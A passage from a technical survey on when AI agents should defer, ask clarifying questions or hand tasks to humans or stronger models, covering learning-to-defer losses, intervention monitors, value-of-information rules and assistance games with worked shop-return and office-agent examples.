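where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Write p(x) for the agent's chance of being right and q(x) for the expert's. The best rule is to defer when p(x) < q(x) − c. An expert who is always right has q(x) = 1, which gives Chow's rule again.

Here is the rule applied to three messages, with a cost of asking of 0.05.

| Message | Agent's chance of being right | Clerk's chance of being right | Gain from deferring, after the cost | Who decides |
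|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Doesn't fit" | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.05 | Agent |
| "Like-for-like" | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.33 | Clerk |
| "Refund my half of the gift" | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.10 | Clerk |

The agent should defer only on the gift, even though it is less sure about "doesn't fit," because a clerk who sees those same ambiguous words can't do any better with them.

The right trigger for handing over a decision depends on whether the helper has information that isn't in the message. If the helper is an expert who makes the best possible prediction from the same message, deferring cuts the error rate from T(x) to A(x), so the gain is the epistemic uncertainty. A shopper who knows the answer can bring the error rate down to zero, so the gain from asking is the total uncertainty, T(x).

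### Training a system to defer

To train a system to defer, a developer needs examples that include the input, the right answer and the expert's answer. The number of errors is hard to minimise directly, so training minimises a smoother substitute called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it over all possible functions yields the optimal rule.

Mozannar and Sontag prove that one natural surrogate loss, which extends earlier work by mixing the classifier's loss with the expert's, is inconsistent, meaning that it can produce the wrong rule even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. In their test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained with this loss learned never to defer. The classifier's training loss fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so training always favoured the classifier.

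Another approach is to train one model to answer and a separate one to predict whether the expert will be right, then defer when the expert has the higher probability. This method is consistent, but a simple classifier may spend its limited capacity on cases that the expert will handle anyway. Mozannar and Sontag instead add "defer" as an extra class and train everything together with the loss

−log p_y(x) − 1{m = y} · log p_defer(x)

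The first term of the loss rewards the network for giving the right answer a high probability, and the second rewards it for deferring when the expert was right. This loss is provably consistent. With 2,000 training images from CIFAR-10, it reached 70.1% accuracy for the classifier and expert combined, against 62.3% for separate models. In simulations where the classifier was too simple to fit all the data, the original loss only matched the separate models. Changing it to ignore the classifier's errors wherever the expert was right gave a 6.4-point advantage, but the changed loss is no longer consistent.

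The consistent loss can also produce impossible estimates of q, the expert's chance of being right. In theory its output p_defer equals q/(1 + q), so a developer can recover q as p_defer/(1 − p_defer), but an output of 0.6 would give q = 1.5. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found values above 1 for 39.4% of test images in a CIFAR-10 simulation. They replaced the shared set of probabilities with a separate yes-or-no output for each class and another for whether the expert is right. Calibration error for the expert's accuracy fell from 7.6%, with the impossible values capped at 1, to 3.0%, and the system's accuracy was comparable or better. A shop that changes the cost of asking, c, as its clerks get busier needs q itself, because the agent has to compare p with q − c.

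### Principals who may answer wrongly

Shoppers can misread a question or pick the wrong option. If a principal is right with the same probability q in every case, the agent needs only a lower threshold. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives it for a small language model that can pass its work to a larger one. With a cost γ for handing over and L for a wrong final answer, the agent should hand over when its chance of success is below

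q − γ/L

If a question costs $1 and a wrong return costs $20, γ/L is 0.05. If shoppers are always right, the agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 0.95. If they are right 90% of the time, the threshold drops to 0.85. If they were right only 60% of the time, it would be 0.55, and the agent shouldn't ask even about "doesn't fit".

This rule treats the reply as final, but the agent could instead combine it with what it already believes. *Evaluating and Improving Interactions with Hazy Oracles* (Lemmer and Corso, 2023) studies people whose input may be wrong, ambiguous or beyond the system's understanding. When the paper's system is unsure, it asks for a new version of the input, such as a rephrased description, then multiplies the probabilities from the two versions and rescales them to sum to 1. If "doesn't fit" gives a refund 0.6 and an exchange 0.4, and the shopper's second message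 gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the products are 0.48 and 0.08, so the probability of a refund becomes 0.86.

Lemmer and Corso tested this on two tasks, following an object through a video and finding an object in a picture from a description. The method cut errors by up to 48% without changing the underlying model. Choosing the best available human input for each picture would have cut errors by over 76%.

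However, multiplying the probabilities treats each input as independent evidence. If a shopper sends "doesn't fit" five times, the method raises the probability of a refund from 0.60 to 0.88, although the shopper has given no new information. An agent that asks people to rephrase would have to detect when they are repeating themselves.

### Waiting before handing over

An agent that takes several steps can hand over a decision now or later. Shaikh treats this choice as an optimal-stopping problem, in which waiting incurs a loss but may bring useful evidence. Suppose the agent has a 0.60 chance of completing a return correctly, a clerk has a 0.95 chance, and the clerk's time counts as a loss of 0.05. Handing over now has an expected loss of 0.10, because the clerk's possible error adds another 0.05.

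The agent could first open the order record, after which its chance of success will be either 0.95 or 0.25, with equal probability. In the good case it continues, at an expected cost of 0.05. In the bad case it hands over, at a cost of 0.10. The average is 0.075, compared with 0.10 for handing over immediately, so opening the record is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.025, or 50 cents. The agent's average confidence after opening the record is still 0.60, the same as now, but opening it helps because the agent can then hand over only in the bad case.

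Shaikh proves that the best policy is to hand over when the chance of success falls below a threshold, and that this threshold may differ from step to step. In a first test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote code and could hand over to one with 7 billion while still writing. This gave better results at equal cost than deciding after the smaller model had finished. The test used the same threshold at every step, so it didn't evaluate the full policy. The proof also assumes that the helper is equally likely to succeed whatever the agent has already done. This assumption may fail if, for example, the agent has just cancelled the wrong order and a clerk is unable to restore it.

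### Intervention advantage

When earlier actions affect whether help can still work, the agent's risk of failure isn't enough to decide whether to hand over. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, propose comparing what would happen with and without help. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let Q_i(h) be the intervention value, the expected utility after intervention i. The intervention advantage is

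τ_i(h) = Q_i(h) − Q_continue(h)

If the agent can only continue or intervene, it should intervene when intervening has the higher expected utility. The utilities already include costs. If the agent can also quit, it should choose whichever of the three actions has the highest expected utility.

Suppose an agent is handling two returns, each with an 80% chance of failing if the agent continues. In one, the agent has chosen the wrong form but hasn't submitted it. In the other, it has cancelled an order that the shop can rarely restore. Success scores 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, and a handover subtracts 0.05.

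| State | Utility of continuing | Clerk's chance of success | Utility of handing over | Intervention advantage | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong form, not submitted | −0.60 | 90% | 0.75 | 1.35 | Hand over |
| Order already cancelled | −0.60 | 10% | −0.85 | −0.25 | Quit |

A rule based only on the risk of failure has to treat both returns alike. If they are equally common, its best option is to quit both, which gives a utility of 0. Deciding separately for each return gives an average utility of 0.375. A more accurate estimate of the risk wouldn't help, because the estimate of 80% is already correct for both.

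### Testing what a monitor should predict

Normal records show only what happened after the action an agent took, so Zhang and colleagues used simulated environments in which they could replay an agent to the same state and try each action from there. In ALFWorld, where agents carry out household tasks through text commands, the actions were to let the agent continue, hand the task to the environment's built-in planner, or quit. Success scored 1 and failure −1, with small penalties for handovers and steps. They measured regret, the utility of the best action tried minus the utility of the action the monitor chose.

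The main comparison changed only what the monitor learned to predict. Each single-number monitor used the same 26 features of the agent's history, learning method and procedure for setting two thresholds. A second set of tests used states from throughout each task, mostly from the middle.

| What the monitor learned to predict | Regret, main tests | Regret, states throughout the task |
|---|---|---|
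| Whether continuing fails | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether the intervention succeeds | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Intervention advantage | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Utility of intervening | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Utilities of continuing and intervening (different decision rule) | 0.069 | 0.095 |

Training on the utility of intervening, rather than on failure, cut regret from 0.513 to 0.094. It also did better than training on intervention advantage, because quitting was possible. An intervention that raises utility from −0.6 to 0.1 has the same advantage as one that raises it from −1.0 to −0.3, but quitting is better than the second intervention.

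The failure score ranked outcomes fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.74. But among states scoring above 0.7, intervening was best in 46% and quitting in 48%, and the two kinds of state were mixed together along the scale.

Zhang and colleagues recalibrated the agents' stated confidence with Platt scaling, which passes scores through a smooth increasing curve. Calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318 even after they chose new thresholds. The curve kept the states in the same order, so a threshold could only divide them in the same ways as before. Calibration still matters when the threshold is calculated from costs, as in Chow's rule.

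### Results with a real handover

The planner was an unusually strong helper, so Zhang and colleagues also ran 300 new ALFWorld tasks in which agents with 7 or 8 billion parameters could hand over to GPT-5.4. After each step, a controller chose whether the agent would continue, hand over or quit.

| Policy | Handed over | Succeeded | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 0% | 24% | −0.719 |
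| Always hand over | 100% | 40% | −0.391 |
| Use predicted failure | 48% | 37% | −0.146 |
| Use predicted results of each action | 35% | 45% | 0.020 |
| Quit at the first decision | 0% | 0% | −0.010 |

The controller trained on the results of each action handed over less often and succeeded more often than the one that used predicted failure. Its utility was 0.166 higher (95% interval 0.153 to 0.176), but only 0.030 higher than that of quitting immediately, since a failure subtracted as much utility as a success added. Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better handovers and how much from quitting at better times.

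The benefit was much smaller on two reasoning benchmarks, where the intervention was to have the same model check its answer with a tool. This is a weak intervention, so there is little to gain from choosing when to use it. Regret fell by 0.029 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 0.019 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, though the interval for HotpotQA included zero.

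A monitor that predicts the intervention's results can make worse decisions than one that predicts failure. When the ALFWorld planner took only two steps and then stopped, a monitor trained on the utility of intervening had a regret of 0.316, compared with 0.232 for one trained on failure. The only monitor that beat the failure monitor predicted the utilities of both continuing and intervening, with a regret of 0.106.

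Trying both continuing and intervening also takes about twice as long as recording only what happens when the agent continues. In a separate ALFWorld experiment with four possible actions, Zhang and colleagues ran fewer extra trials by choosing the state-action pairs on which the parts of their model disagreed most, as in active learning. With a quarter of the extra trials, they kept 92% of the improvement, compared with 79% when they spread the same number of trials evenly. They used this disagreement to help choose training data, but the resulting controller used predicted utilities to decide when to intervene.

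### Accurate warnings that cause harm

An intervention can also ruin a task that was going well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic to predict whether an agent would fail. If the predicted risk passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's instructions. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it hadn't seen.

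On HotpotQA, even the best of four versions of this system reduced the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64.0% to 38.5%. Another agent, GLM-4.7, stayed at 70.3%. No version improved any of the three agents on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants.

Vasudev and colleagues explain these results with three rates. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

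p·r − (1 − p)·d

which is positive when p > d/(r + d). In a pilot of 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, with r about 12% and d about 56%. The formula puts the break-even failure rate at 82%, so intervention should help. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best version raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

Accuracy matters, because a critic that never interrupted a successful run would bring d close to zero. But Vasudev and colleagues estimate that perfect prediction would add only 4 to 8 percentage points, because their agents made poor use of corrections. Asking a shopper a question might disrupt the agent less than undoing its last action. Neither Vasudev and colleagues' study nor Zhang and colleagues' experiments used human helpers, so neither measured rates for real check-ins.

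### When a risk threshold is enough

Lin and colleagues explain that a plain threshold on risk is still optimal if intervention advantage rises with risk. Chow's rule meets this condition because abstaining has a fixed payoff, and Shaikh's rule meets it because the helper's reliability never changes.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the checking step on the reasoning benchmarks with one that always returned the right answer, with a penalty of 0.10 for each use. A right answer was worth 1 and a wrong one −0.5, so intervening scored 0.9 and continuing scored 1 − 1.5p on average, where p is the probability of failure. Intervening is therefore better whenever p exceeds 1/15, regardless of anything else about the state.

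A threshold can also work well in practice when the helper usually makes better decisions than the system asking for help. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) had a smaller model choose actions and pass a step to a larger model when its uncertainty was too high. They set the threshold to produce a chosen number of calls to the larger model per task, much as a labelling budget sets the threshold in training. The system matched the larger model's success rate while passing on about 15% of decisions.

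Much of that improvement didn't depend on uncertainty. In MiniGrid, a set of simple navigation tasks, Qwen3-80B alone succeeded 85.5% of the time. Passing random steps to GPT-5.2 raised this to 93.0%, and passing the most uncertain steps raised it to 95.0%. On ALFWorld, choosing steps by the best-performing uncertainty score led to 80.8% success, compared with 77.0% for choosing at random and 78.3% for using GPT-5.2 at every step.

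Developers with replay data can test whether their system needs more than a risk score. Zhang and colleagues propose training one model to predict the best action from the score alone and another from the score plus the agent's history. Across 84 combinations of tasks, agents and interventions, the improvement in prediction from adding the history had a correlation of 0.72 with the reduction in regret from a controller that uses more than the score. Part of this correlation is automatic because the test and the controller use the same features.

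## Value of information as a rule for asking

Zhang and colleagues had to replay tasks to find out what an intervention was worth. But an agent can use its own beliefs to estimate the value of an answer before asking a question. Raiffa and Schlaifer set out this method from decision theory in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Howard developed it in *Information Value Theory* (1966). An agent that follows it asks only if the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the burden of asking.

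### Calculating what an answer is worth

Let θ be the fact that the agent is missing, such as whether the shopper wants a refund or an exchange, and let b(θ) be the probability it gives to each possibility. If U(θ,a) is the utility of action a when θ is true, the value of acting now is

V(b) = max_a Σ_θ b(θ) U(θ,a)

An answer y to question q would change the agent's beliefs from b to b_y. The agent doesn't yet know which answer it will get, so it averages over the possible ones. The value of information is

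VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

and the agent should ask if VoI(q) is greater than the cost c.

Suppose again that a wrong return costs $20 and a question costs $1. For "doesn't fit", the agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to a refund. The expected loss is 0.4 × $20 = $8 for filing a refund and $12 for filing an exchange, so V(b) is −$8. If the agent asks "Refund or exchange?" and the shopper answers correctly, the expected loss falls to zero. The answer is worth $8, which is more than the $1 cost, so the agent should ask. No question about this return can be worth more than $8, because this answer already removes all the uncertainty.

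The answer to a vaguer question is worth less. Suppose the agent asks whether another size would suit, and 90% of the shoppers who want an exchange would say yes, as would 20% of those who want a refund. The agent would then file an exchange after a yes and a refund after a no. It would be wrong about the 12% of all shoppers who want a refund but say yes, and the 4% who want an exchange but say no. The expected loss is 0.16 × $20 = $3.20, so the answer is worth $4.80.

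If all errors are equally harmful and the answer reveals the correct choice, the value-of-information rule reduces to Chow's rule, with the penalty for asking a question replacing the penalty for abstaining.

If we ignore the burden of asking, an answer can't have a negative expected value, because the agent can always go ahead with what it had planned. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that extends Howard's result. The proof assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, picks the best action under those beliefs, and has the same actions available before and after asking. Vasudev and colleagues' agents broke the second condition when they responded badly to accurate warnings. The proof also shows that an agent gains nothing from asking if it would do the same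 thing whatever the answer.

### Information that changes no decision

Many methods instead choose the question with the largest expected information gain, the quantity that BALD uses to choose labels. Information gain doesn't depend on what the agent will do with the answer. Suppose the agent considers four reasons why the jacket doesn't fit equally likely, and the reason has no bearing on what the shopper wants. Asking "What's wrong with the fit?" removes 2 bits of uncertainty but is worth $0, while asking "Refund or exchange?" removes 0.97 bits and is worth $8.

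Information gain also doesn't depend on how much a mistake costs. If the shopper were returning socks, and a wrong return cost only 50 cents, asking "Refund or exchange?" would still remove 0.97 bits of uncertainty. But the answer would be worth only 20 cents, so the agent shouldn't spend $1 to get it.

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this distinction. An agent must produce a plan, such as a delivery route or a staff rota, from records that are partly out of date, while a simulated operator knows the missing facts. Optimisation software calculates how much knowing each fact would improve the plan. In a task about blending sweets, using the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend unchanged, so asking about it doesn't help. Asking about the price of maltose is useful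 because the answer changes the best blend.

The benchmark pairs many of the useful facts with look-alikes that make no difference. For example, one vehicle's early return time changes the best route, while another's doesn't. The operator answers only specific questions, so an agent can't ask whether there is anything else it should know. Three of the four models tested asked questions regularly. Before submitting a first plan, they had learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the look-alikes. On one group of larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol learned only 37% of the facts that mattered, even though it asked about 11 questions per task.

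Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their agent REVOIR, which estimates the value of information, with a version that estimates information gain but is otherwise the same. Both answered ambiguous questions from a simulated user, and an AI judge scored the answers from 0 to 1. With Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, REVOIR reached its best score, 0.55, with 5.6 clarifying questions per conversation. The other version asked up to 9.1 and never scored above 0.54. The scores are close, so the main benefit was that the user had fewer questions to answer.

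Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information, in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability the agent gives to the truth. That reward suits a system whose job is to predict well, which is close to the purpose of a label query, but it suits a pending action only if better probabilities are all the action needs.

### An algorithm for language-model agents

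A shop could write down the two possible requests and their costs by hand. For open-ended requests, *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the language model supply most of the numbers. Each round works as follows.

1. The model proposes a few questions, five at a time in the guessing games described below. All are yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, which keeps the list of possible answers short.
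2. The model states a probability for each possible θ. Together with a given utility for each outcome, these probabilities determine V(b).
3. For each question, the model predicts how the user would reply if each θ were true. Weighting these predictions by b gives the probability of each reply, p(y).
4. For each possible reply, the program adds the question and the imagined reply to the conversation and prompts the model to state its probabilities again. This gives b_y and V(b_y).
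5. The program calculates VoI(q) − c for every question. If the highest result is positive, the agent puts that question to the user, adds the real answer to the conversation and starts another round. Otherwise it stops and takes the best action under its current beliefs. It also stops when it reaches a maximum number of questions.

With five yes-or-no questions, the model has to restate its beliefs for ten imagined replies before it asks anything.

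Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains. In the first, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals, and a correct guess scored 1. In the second, it had to choose among 15 diagnoses in cases drawn from real conversations between doctors and patients, and a correct diagnosis scored 10. They combined these two into a single test with mixed stakes. In the third, the agent saw five of a user's past flight choices and had to predict the next. The fourth was a simulated online shop, and they removed details such as size and colour from the user's request.

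Dong and colleagues compared the value-of-information method with four baselines: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, prompting the model to decide when to ask, and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. They tried several settings for the fixed number and the threshold. The value-of-information method had no such setting to tune, yet they report that it matched or beat the best baseline in 18 of 20 conditions.

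A confidence threshold works poorly when some games have higher stakes than others. At 90% confidence, further questions can add at most 0.1 to the expected score for an animal but up to 1 for a diagnosis. In one medical game with a penalty of 0.05 per question, the threshold method stopped at 90% confidence with the wrong diagnosis, although the next question still had an estimated value of 0.70. The value-of-information method asked several more questions and got the diagnosis right. In an animal game, both methods already had the right animal when the value-of-information method stopped, well before the threshold method did.

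Here is how the method did with Gemini 2.5 Flash in the mixed test as the cost of a question rose.

| Cost per question | Best baseline | Its utility | Utility with value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
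| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The lead of 1.36 at a cost of 0.05 is the largest that Dong and colleagues report. However, another table in the same paper gives a lead of only 0.26 for the same model, test and cost. The count of 18 also seems to include near misses as matches. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, for instance, the method scored 14.14, while always asking 20 questions scored 14.40.

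In the last row of the table, the method did worse than acting at once. If the model's beliefs were accurate, that couldn't happen on average, because the method asks a question only when the expected net gain is positive. The result suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help.

### Beliefs that don't add up

Step 4 is one likely source of such overestimates. The agent's beliefs after each possible reply should average out to its beliefs before the question, but nothing in the procedure ensures this. Suppose the agent estimates that a refund is 60% likely. It then considers asking whether the jacket is blue, and estimates 70% after a yes and 66% after a no. If both replies are equally likely, its expected chance of being right seems to rise from 60% to 68%. At $20 per error, that increase is worth $1.60, so the agent pays $1 to ask about a colour that is irrelevant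 to the decision.

Dong and colleagues found that the model's confidence in its top guess was reasonably well calibrated for animals and less so for diagnoses, where the stakes were ten times higher. Good calibration alone wouldn't rule out the colour question, because that error is in how the beliefs change.

Classical theory avoids the problem by assuming an explicit probability model from which the agent can calculate every update. Lin and colleagues point out that a language-model agent generally has no such model. Its beliefs are implicit in its parameters and in the text it has read. It may also be unsure whether its own reasoning is sound, and classical theory normally leaves out this kind of uncertainty.

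Another weakness is that someone still has to express the burden of a question in the same units as the harm of a wrong diagnosis, even though the developer doesn't have to set a threshold. Dong and colleagues use a fixed penalty per question and acknowledge that the real burden on a person is hard to model. In a later test that measured this burden differently, a value-of-information gate saved no user attention.

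### Looking more than one question ahead

The algorithm assumes the agent will act right after the next answer, so it can miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose an express exchange succeeds only if the shopper has the receipt and hasn't worn the jacket, and each of these has an even chance of being true. A successful express exchange is worth 10, a failed one loses 10, and the ordinary procedure is worth 0. The agent's best choice now is the ordinary procedure. If it learned only that the shopper has the receipt, the express exchange would have an even chance of success and an expected value of 0, which is no better than the ordinary procedure. The same is true if it learned only that the jacket is unworn.

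Each question on its own is therefore worth nothing, so an agent that looks only one question ahead never asks. But an agent that knew both facts would use the express exchange in the quarter of cases where it works, for an average gain of 2.5. Each question subtracts 0.5, and the second is needed only half the time, so asking subtracts 0.75 on average. The agent that never asks misses an average net gain of 1.75.

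In realistic tasks too, a fact can start to matter only once the agent knows other facts. In a ride-scheduling problem, Tang and colleagues found that a 25-minute limit on each ride made no difference to an agent that knew only the records. An agent that knew all the other hidden facts, but not whether the limit applied, could lose 14% of the best plan's value in the worse of the two cases (limit or no limit).

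Looking ahead also matters because the agent could ask later, when it may know more but have less freedom to change course. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes an upper bound on the value an answer still has. If a share C of the agent's actions so far depend on the missing fact, an answer now is worth at most 1 − C of what it was worth at the start. For example, if four of the agent's five actions so far followed from a guess that the shopper wants a refund, an answer is worth at most a fifth of its original value.

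They measured the loss by supplying missing information partway through tasks that required several tools, then estimating the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. When the agent didn't know what it was supposed to produce, this chance was 0.40 without help, 0.78 if the information arrived a tenth of the way through, 0.50 at three-tenths and 0.39 at seven-tenths. When the agent didn't know which data to use, the chance fell more slowly, from 0.46 at one-tenth to 0.36 at halfway, compared with 0.33 without help. Some of these averages come from very few tasks, but the basic pattern is what one would expect, since a wrong goal affects everything that follows.

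Finally, the agent may learn by acting. If the shopper sees the form as soon as the agent files it and can undo a mistake for $2, filing a refund for "doesn't fit" costs 0.4 × $2 = $0.80 on average, less than the $1 question. REVOIR accounts for this by simulating the user's corrections as well as their answers. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the simulated user correct wrong answers, REVOIR with Llama-3.1-8B was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total. At its best, it scored 0.57 with 3.6 questions and corrections per conversation, while the information-gain version needed 6.9 to score 0.58.

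### Adding the value of later cases

So far, the answer has mattered only for the agent's current action. A label query has no current action, but the same definitions can cover both label queries and check-ins. The formula below follows from these definitions but is not a published result.

Suppose that after the present case the system will handle N more of a certain kind. Let b include everything the answer might bear on, from this shopper's wishes to the meaning of "like-for-like". Write V_now(b) for the expected utility of the best action in the present case and V_later(b) for the expected utility of the system's decision in one later case. If utilities add up across cases, and today's action doesn't affect the later ones, an answer y is worth

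[E_y V_now(b_y) − V_now(b)] + N · [E_y V_later(b_y) − V_later(b)]

The first bracket is the gain on the pending action, and the second is the gain on each future case.

| Request | Gain on the pending action | Gain on future cases |
|---|---|---|
| Label query | None, since no action is pending | Yes |
| Check-in by a frozen model | Yes | None, since the model doesn't keep the answer |
| Check-in by a system that learns on the job | Yes | Yes |

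When every error costs the same, the second term is the expected error reduction from the section on label selection, multiplied by N and by the cost of an error. By the five models' estimates, an answer about "like-for-like" cuts the error on the message "Swap it for the same one" by 0.19, which is worth $3.80 each time the message arrives, while an answer about "doesn't fit" doesn't reduce that error. Either answer is worth $8 to the agent that has to file a return now. If 100 of the "swap" messages are still to come, the "like-for-like" answer is worth another $380 as a label, and the "doesn't fit" answer is worth nothing more.

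However, that $380 assumes that the agent will never ask the later shoppers. If asking costs $1 per shopper, the agent would ask all of them without the label and pay $100 in total, so the label can't save more than $100. A single label would save nothing, because the expected loss from acting without asking would still be $5.20 per later message if the answer was "exchange" and $3.40 if it was "refund". Both are more than $1, so the agent would keep asking every shopper. Cheap check-ins therefore make labels less valuable, and labels save money only when there are enough of them to make the agent stop asking.

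The two gains may also go to different people. The shopper who answers gets the first, and the shop and other shoppers get the second. A shop that counts both when deciding whether to interrupt is asking one shopper to do unpaid labelling for the others. This conflict disappears when the agent works for a single person or organisation with a long run of similar tasks.

### Three questions, three orders

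Consider an office agent with such a principal. A question costs 0.5, and the principal's answer always settles the matter.

In case A, the agent must choose between two options, each equally likely to be the one the principal wants. A wrong choice causes a loss of 10, so the expected loss is 0.5 × 10 = 5. The same choice will never come up again.

An agent is 90% sure which naming convention its principal wants for a file. Each wrong name counts as a loss of 1, so the expected loss on this file is 0.1. The same convention will apply to 1,000 more files, and the agent would make the same guess each time, so the expected loss on those files is 100.

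**C. A deletion.** In a case that will not recur, the agent is 99% sure that the principal wants a folder deleted. Deleting a folder the principal wanted to keep causes a loss of 1,000, and keeping an unwanted one causes a loss of 20. The expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 if the agent deletes the folder and 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 if it keeps it. Deleting is therefore the agent's best action without an answer from the principal, and an answer would remove the expected loss of 10.

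| Case | Entropy (bits) | Value now | Value as a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. One-off choice | 1.00 | 5 | 0 |
| B. Naming convention | 0.47 | 0.1 | 100 |
| C. Deletion | 0.08 | 10 | 0 |

Entropy ranks the cases A, B, C, while immediate value ranks them C, A, B. Only B has any value as a training label.

A frozen agent should ask about A and C but not B, because asking about B is worth only 0.1 and costs 0.5. No entropy threshold can produce this behaviour, since any threshold low enough to include C also includes B. A developer buying labels at the same price should buy only B. An agent that remembers the answers should ask about all three, because the value of asking about B rises to 100.1, almost all of it from files the agent hasn't yet seen.

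In the deletion example, the value of asking depends on the agent's alternatives. If leaving an unwanted folder in place caused a loss of 5 instead of 20, the agent would leave it there, with an expected loss of 4.95, and an answer would be worth 4.95 instead of 10. If leaving it in place caused no loss, the agent would have no reason to ask.

The value of asking about the deletion is also very sensitive to the agent's confidence. With the original costs, the answer is worth more than 0.5 when the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 2,000. An agent that estimates the chance at 1 in 3,000 will delete without asking, even if the true chance is 1 in 100 and it should have asked. The developer would need records of many deletions to tell those two probabilities apart reliably. Requiring approval for every deletion avoids relying on the estimate.

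### Assistance games

With the two-term formula, the designer has to decide which later cases count and what they are worth. An assistance game includes those cases in the problem itself. In it, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes the assistant as initially uncertain about that function. The person knows it, and everything the person says or does is evidence about it.

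Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, contrast assistance games with the more usual approach of learning a reward function from human feedback and then choosing actions to maximise it. They show that reward learning with active queries is equivalent to a two-phase assistance game, in which all the questions come before any actions. In a general assistance game, one policy chooses between questions and actions at every step, using a single set of beliefs about what the person wants.

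The assistant decides whether to ask based on total expected reward over the rest of the game. If the game includes the 1,000 files in case B, the assistant asks about the naming convention early, because the total includes every error the answer would prevent. It asks about the deletion because the answer affects the action it is about to take. The total includes both kinds of gain, so the assistant doesn't need separate scores for labels and check-ins.

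Such an assistant can also plan around answers it doesn't yet have. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, a robot has to bake a pie but doesn't know which filling the person wants, and the person is out. The robot can make the crust, which it needs either way, and ask about the filling later. An agent that looks only one question ahead can't represent that plan.

The shared beliefs cover only what the designer has included in the game. If the hidden state consists of one shopper's wishes, the assistant learns only about that shopper. It would value a label that helps with other shoppers' slang only if the hidden state included the slang's meaning and the game included those shoppers.

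### Why exact solutions are out of reach

If the designer fixes a model of how the person behaves, the game becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a decision-maker that can't see the true state of the world and has to plan using its beliefs about it. An optimal plan covers every possible history. With five possible questions, three possible answers to each and ten turns, there are 15¹⁰ conversations, or about 577 billion. Looking one question ahead requires simulating only 15 answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues add that existing solvers can't handle goals and replies expressed in ordinary language.

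Treating the person's behaviour as fixed ignores the fact that a person who knows the assistant is learning may choose actions that teach it something. An ideal solution therefore has to work out both players' strategies together. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that one can still write this problem as a POMDP, but the number of actions grows exponentially with the number of possible reward functions. This is because the planner has to choose a whole rule for the person, with one action for each reward function the person might have. With four possible actions and ten possible reward functions, there are 4¹⁰ such rules, or just over a million, at every step. Malik and colleagues reduce the computation by using the fact that the person already knows the reward function.

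The recent paper *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, presents the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games in which the assistant sees only the person's actions. It measures success by how far the pair's total utility falls short of what the best joint strategy would have achieved.

REVOIR tries to approximate the solution for language-model agents. In the question-answering test, it keeps five guesses about what the user means, and a language model scores how well each guess fits the conversation. For each of five possible questions, it then simulates one answer per guess, and it checks whether the best question is worth more than acting. The user model is another prompt to a language model, so the quality of the agent's decisions is limited by how accurately it models the person.

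On ADAPT, a set of simulated cooking tasks in which the user has hidden preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an agent that always asked. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005 on a scale where satisfying every preference earned 1, so REVOIR skipped most questions because it expected almost nothing from the answers. The users were simulated, and REVOIR did no further training on their answers.

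## Methods that use one signal for both jobs

In an assistance game, the agent uses one set of beliefs to decide both when to ask and what to learn, but nobody can solve such games exactly for realistic tasks. Simpler methods use the same signal directly for both decisions. For the oldest of these methods, there is a proof that abstaining well and choosing well which examples to label are nearly the same problem, if the input always determines the right answer.

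### Asking wherever the remaining rules disagree

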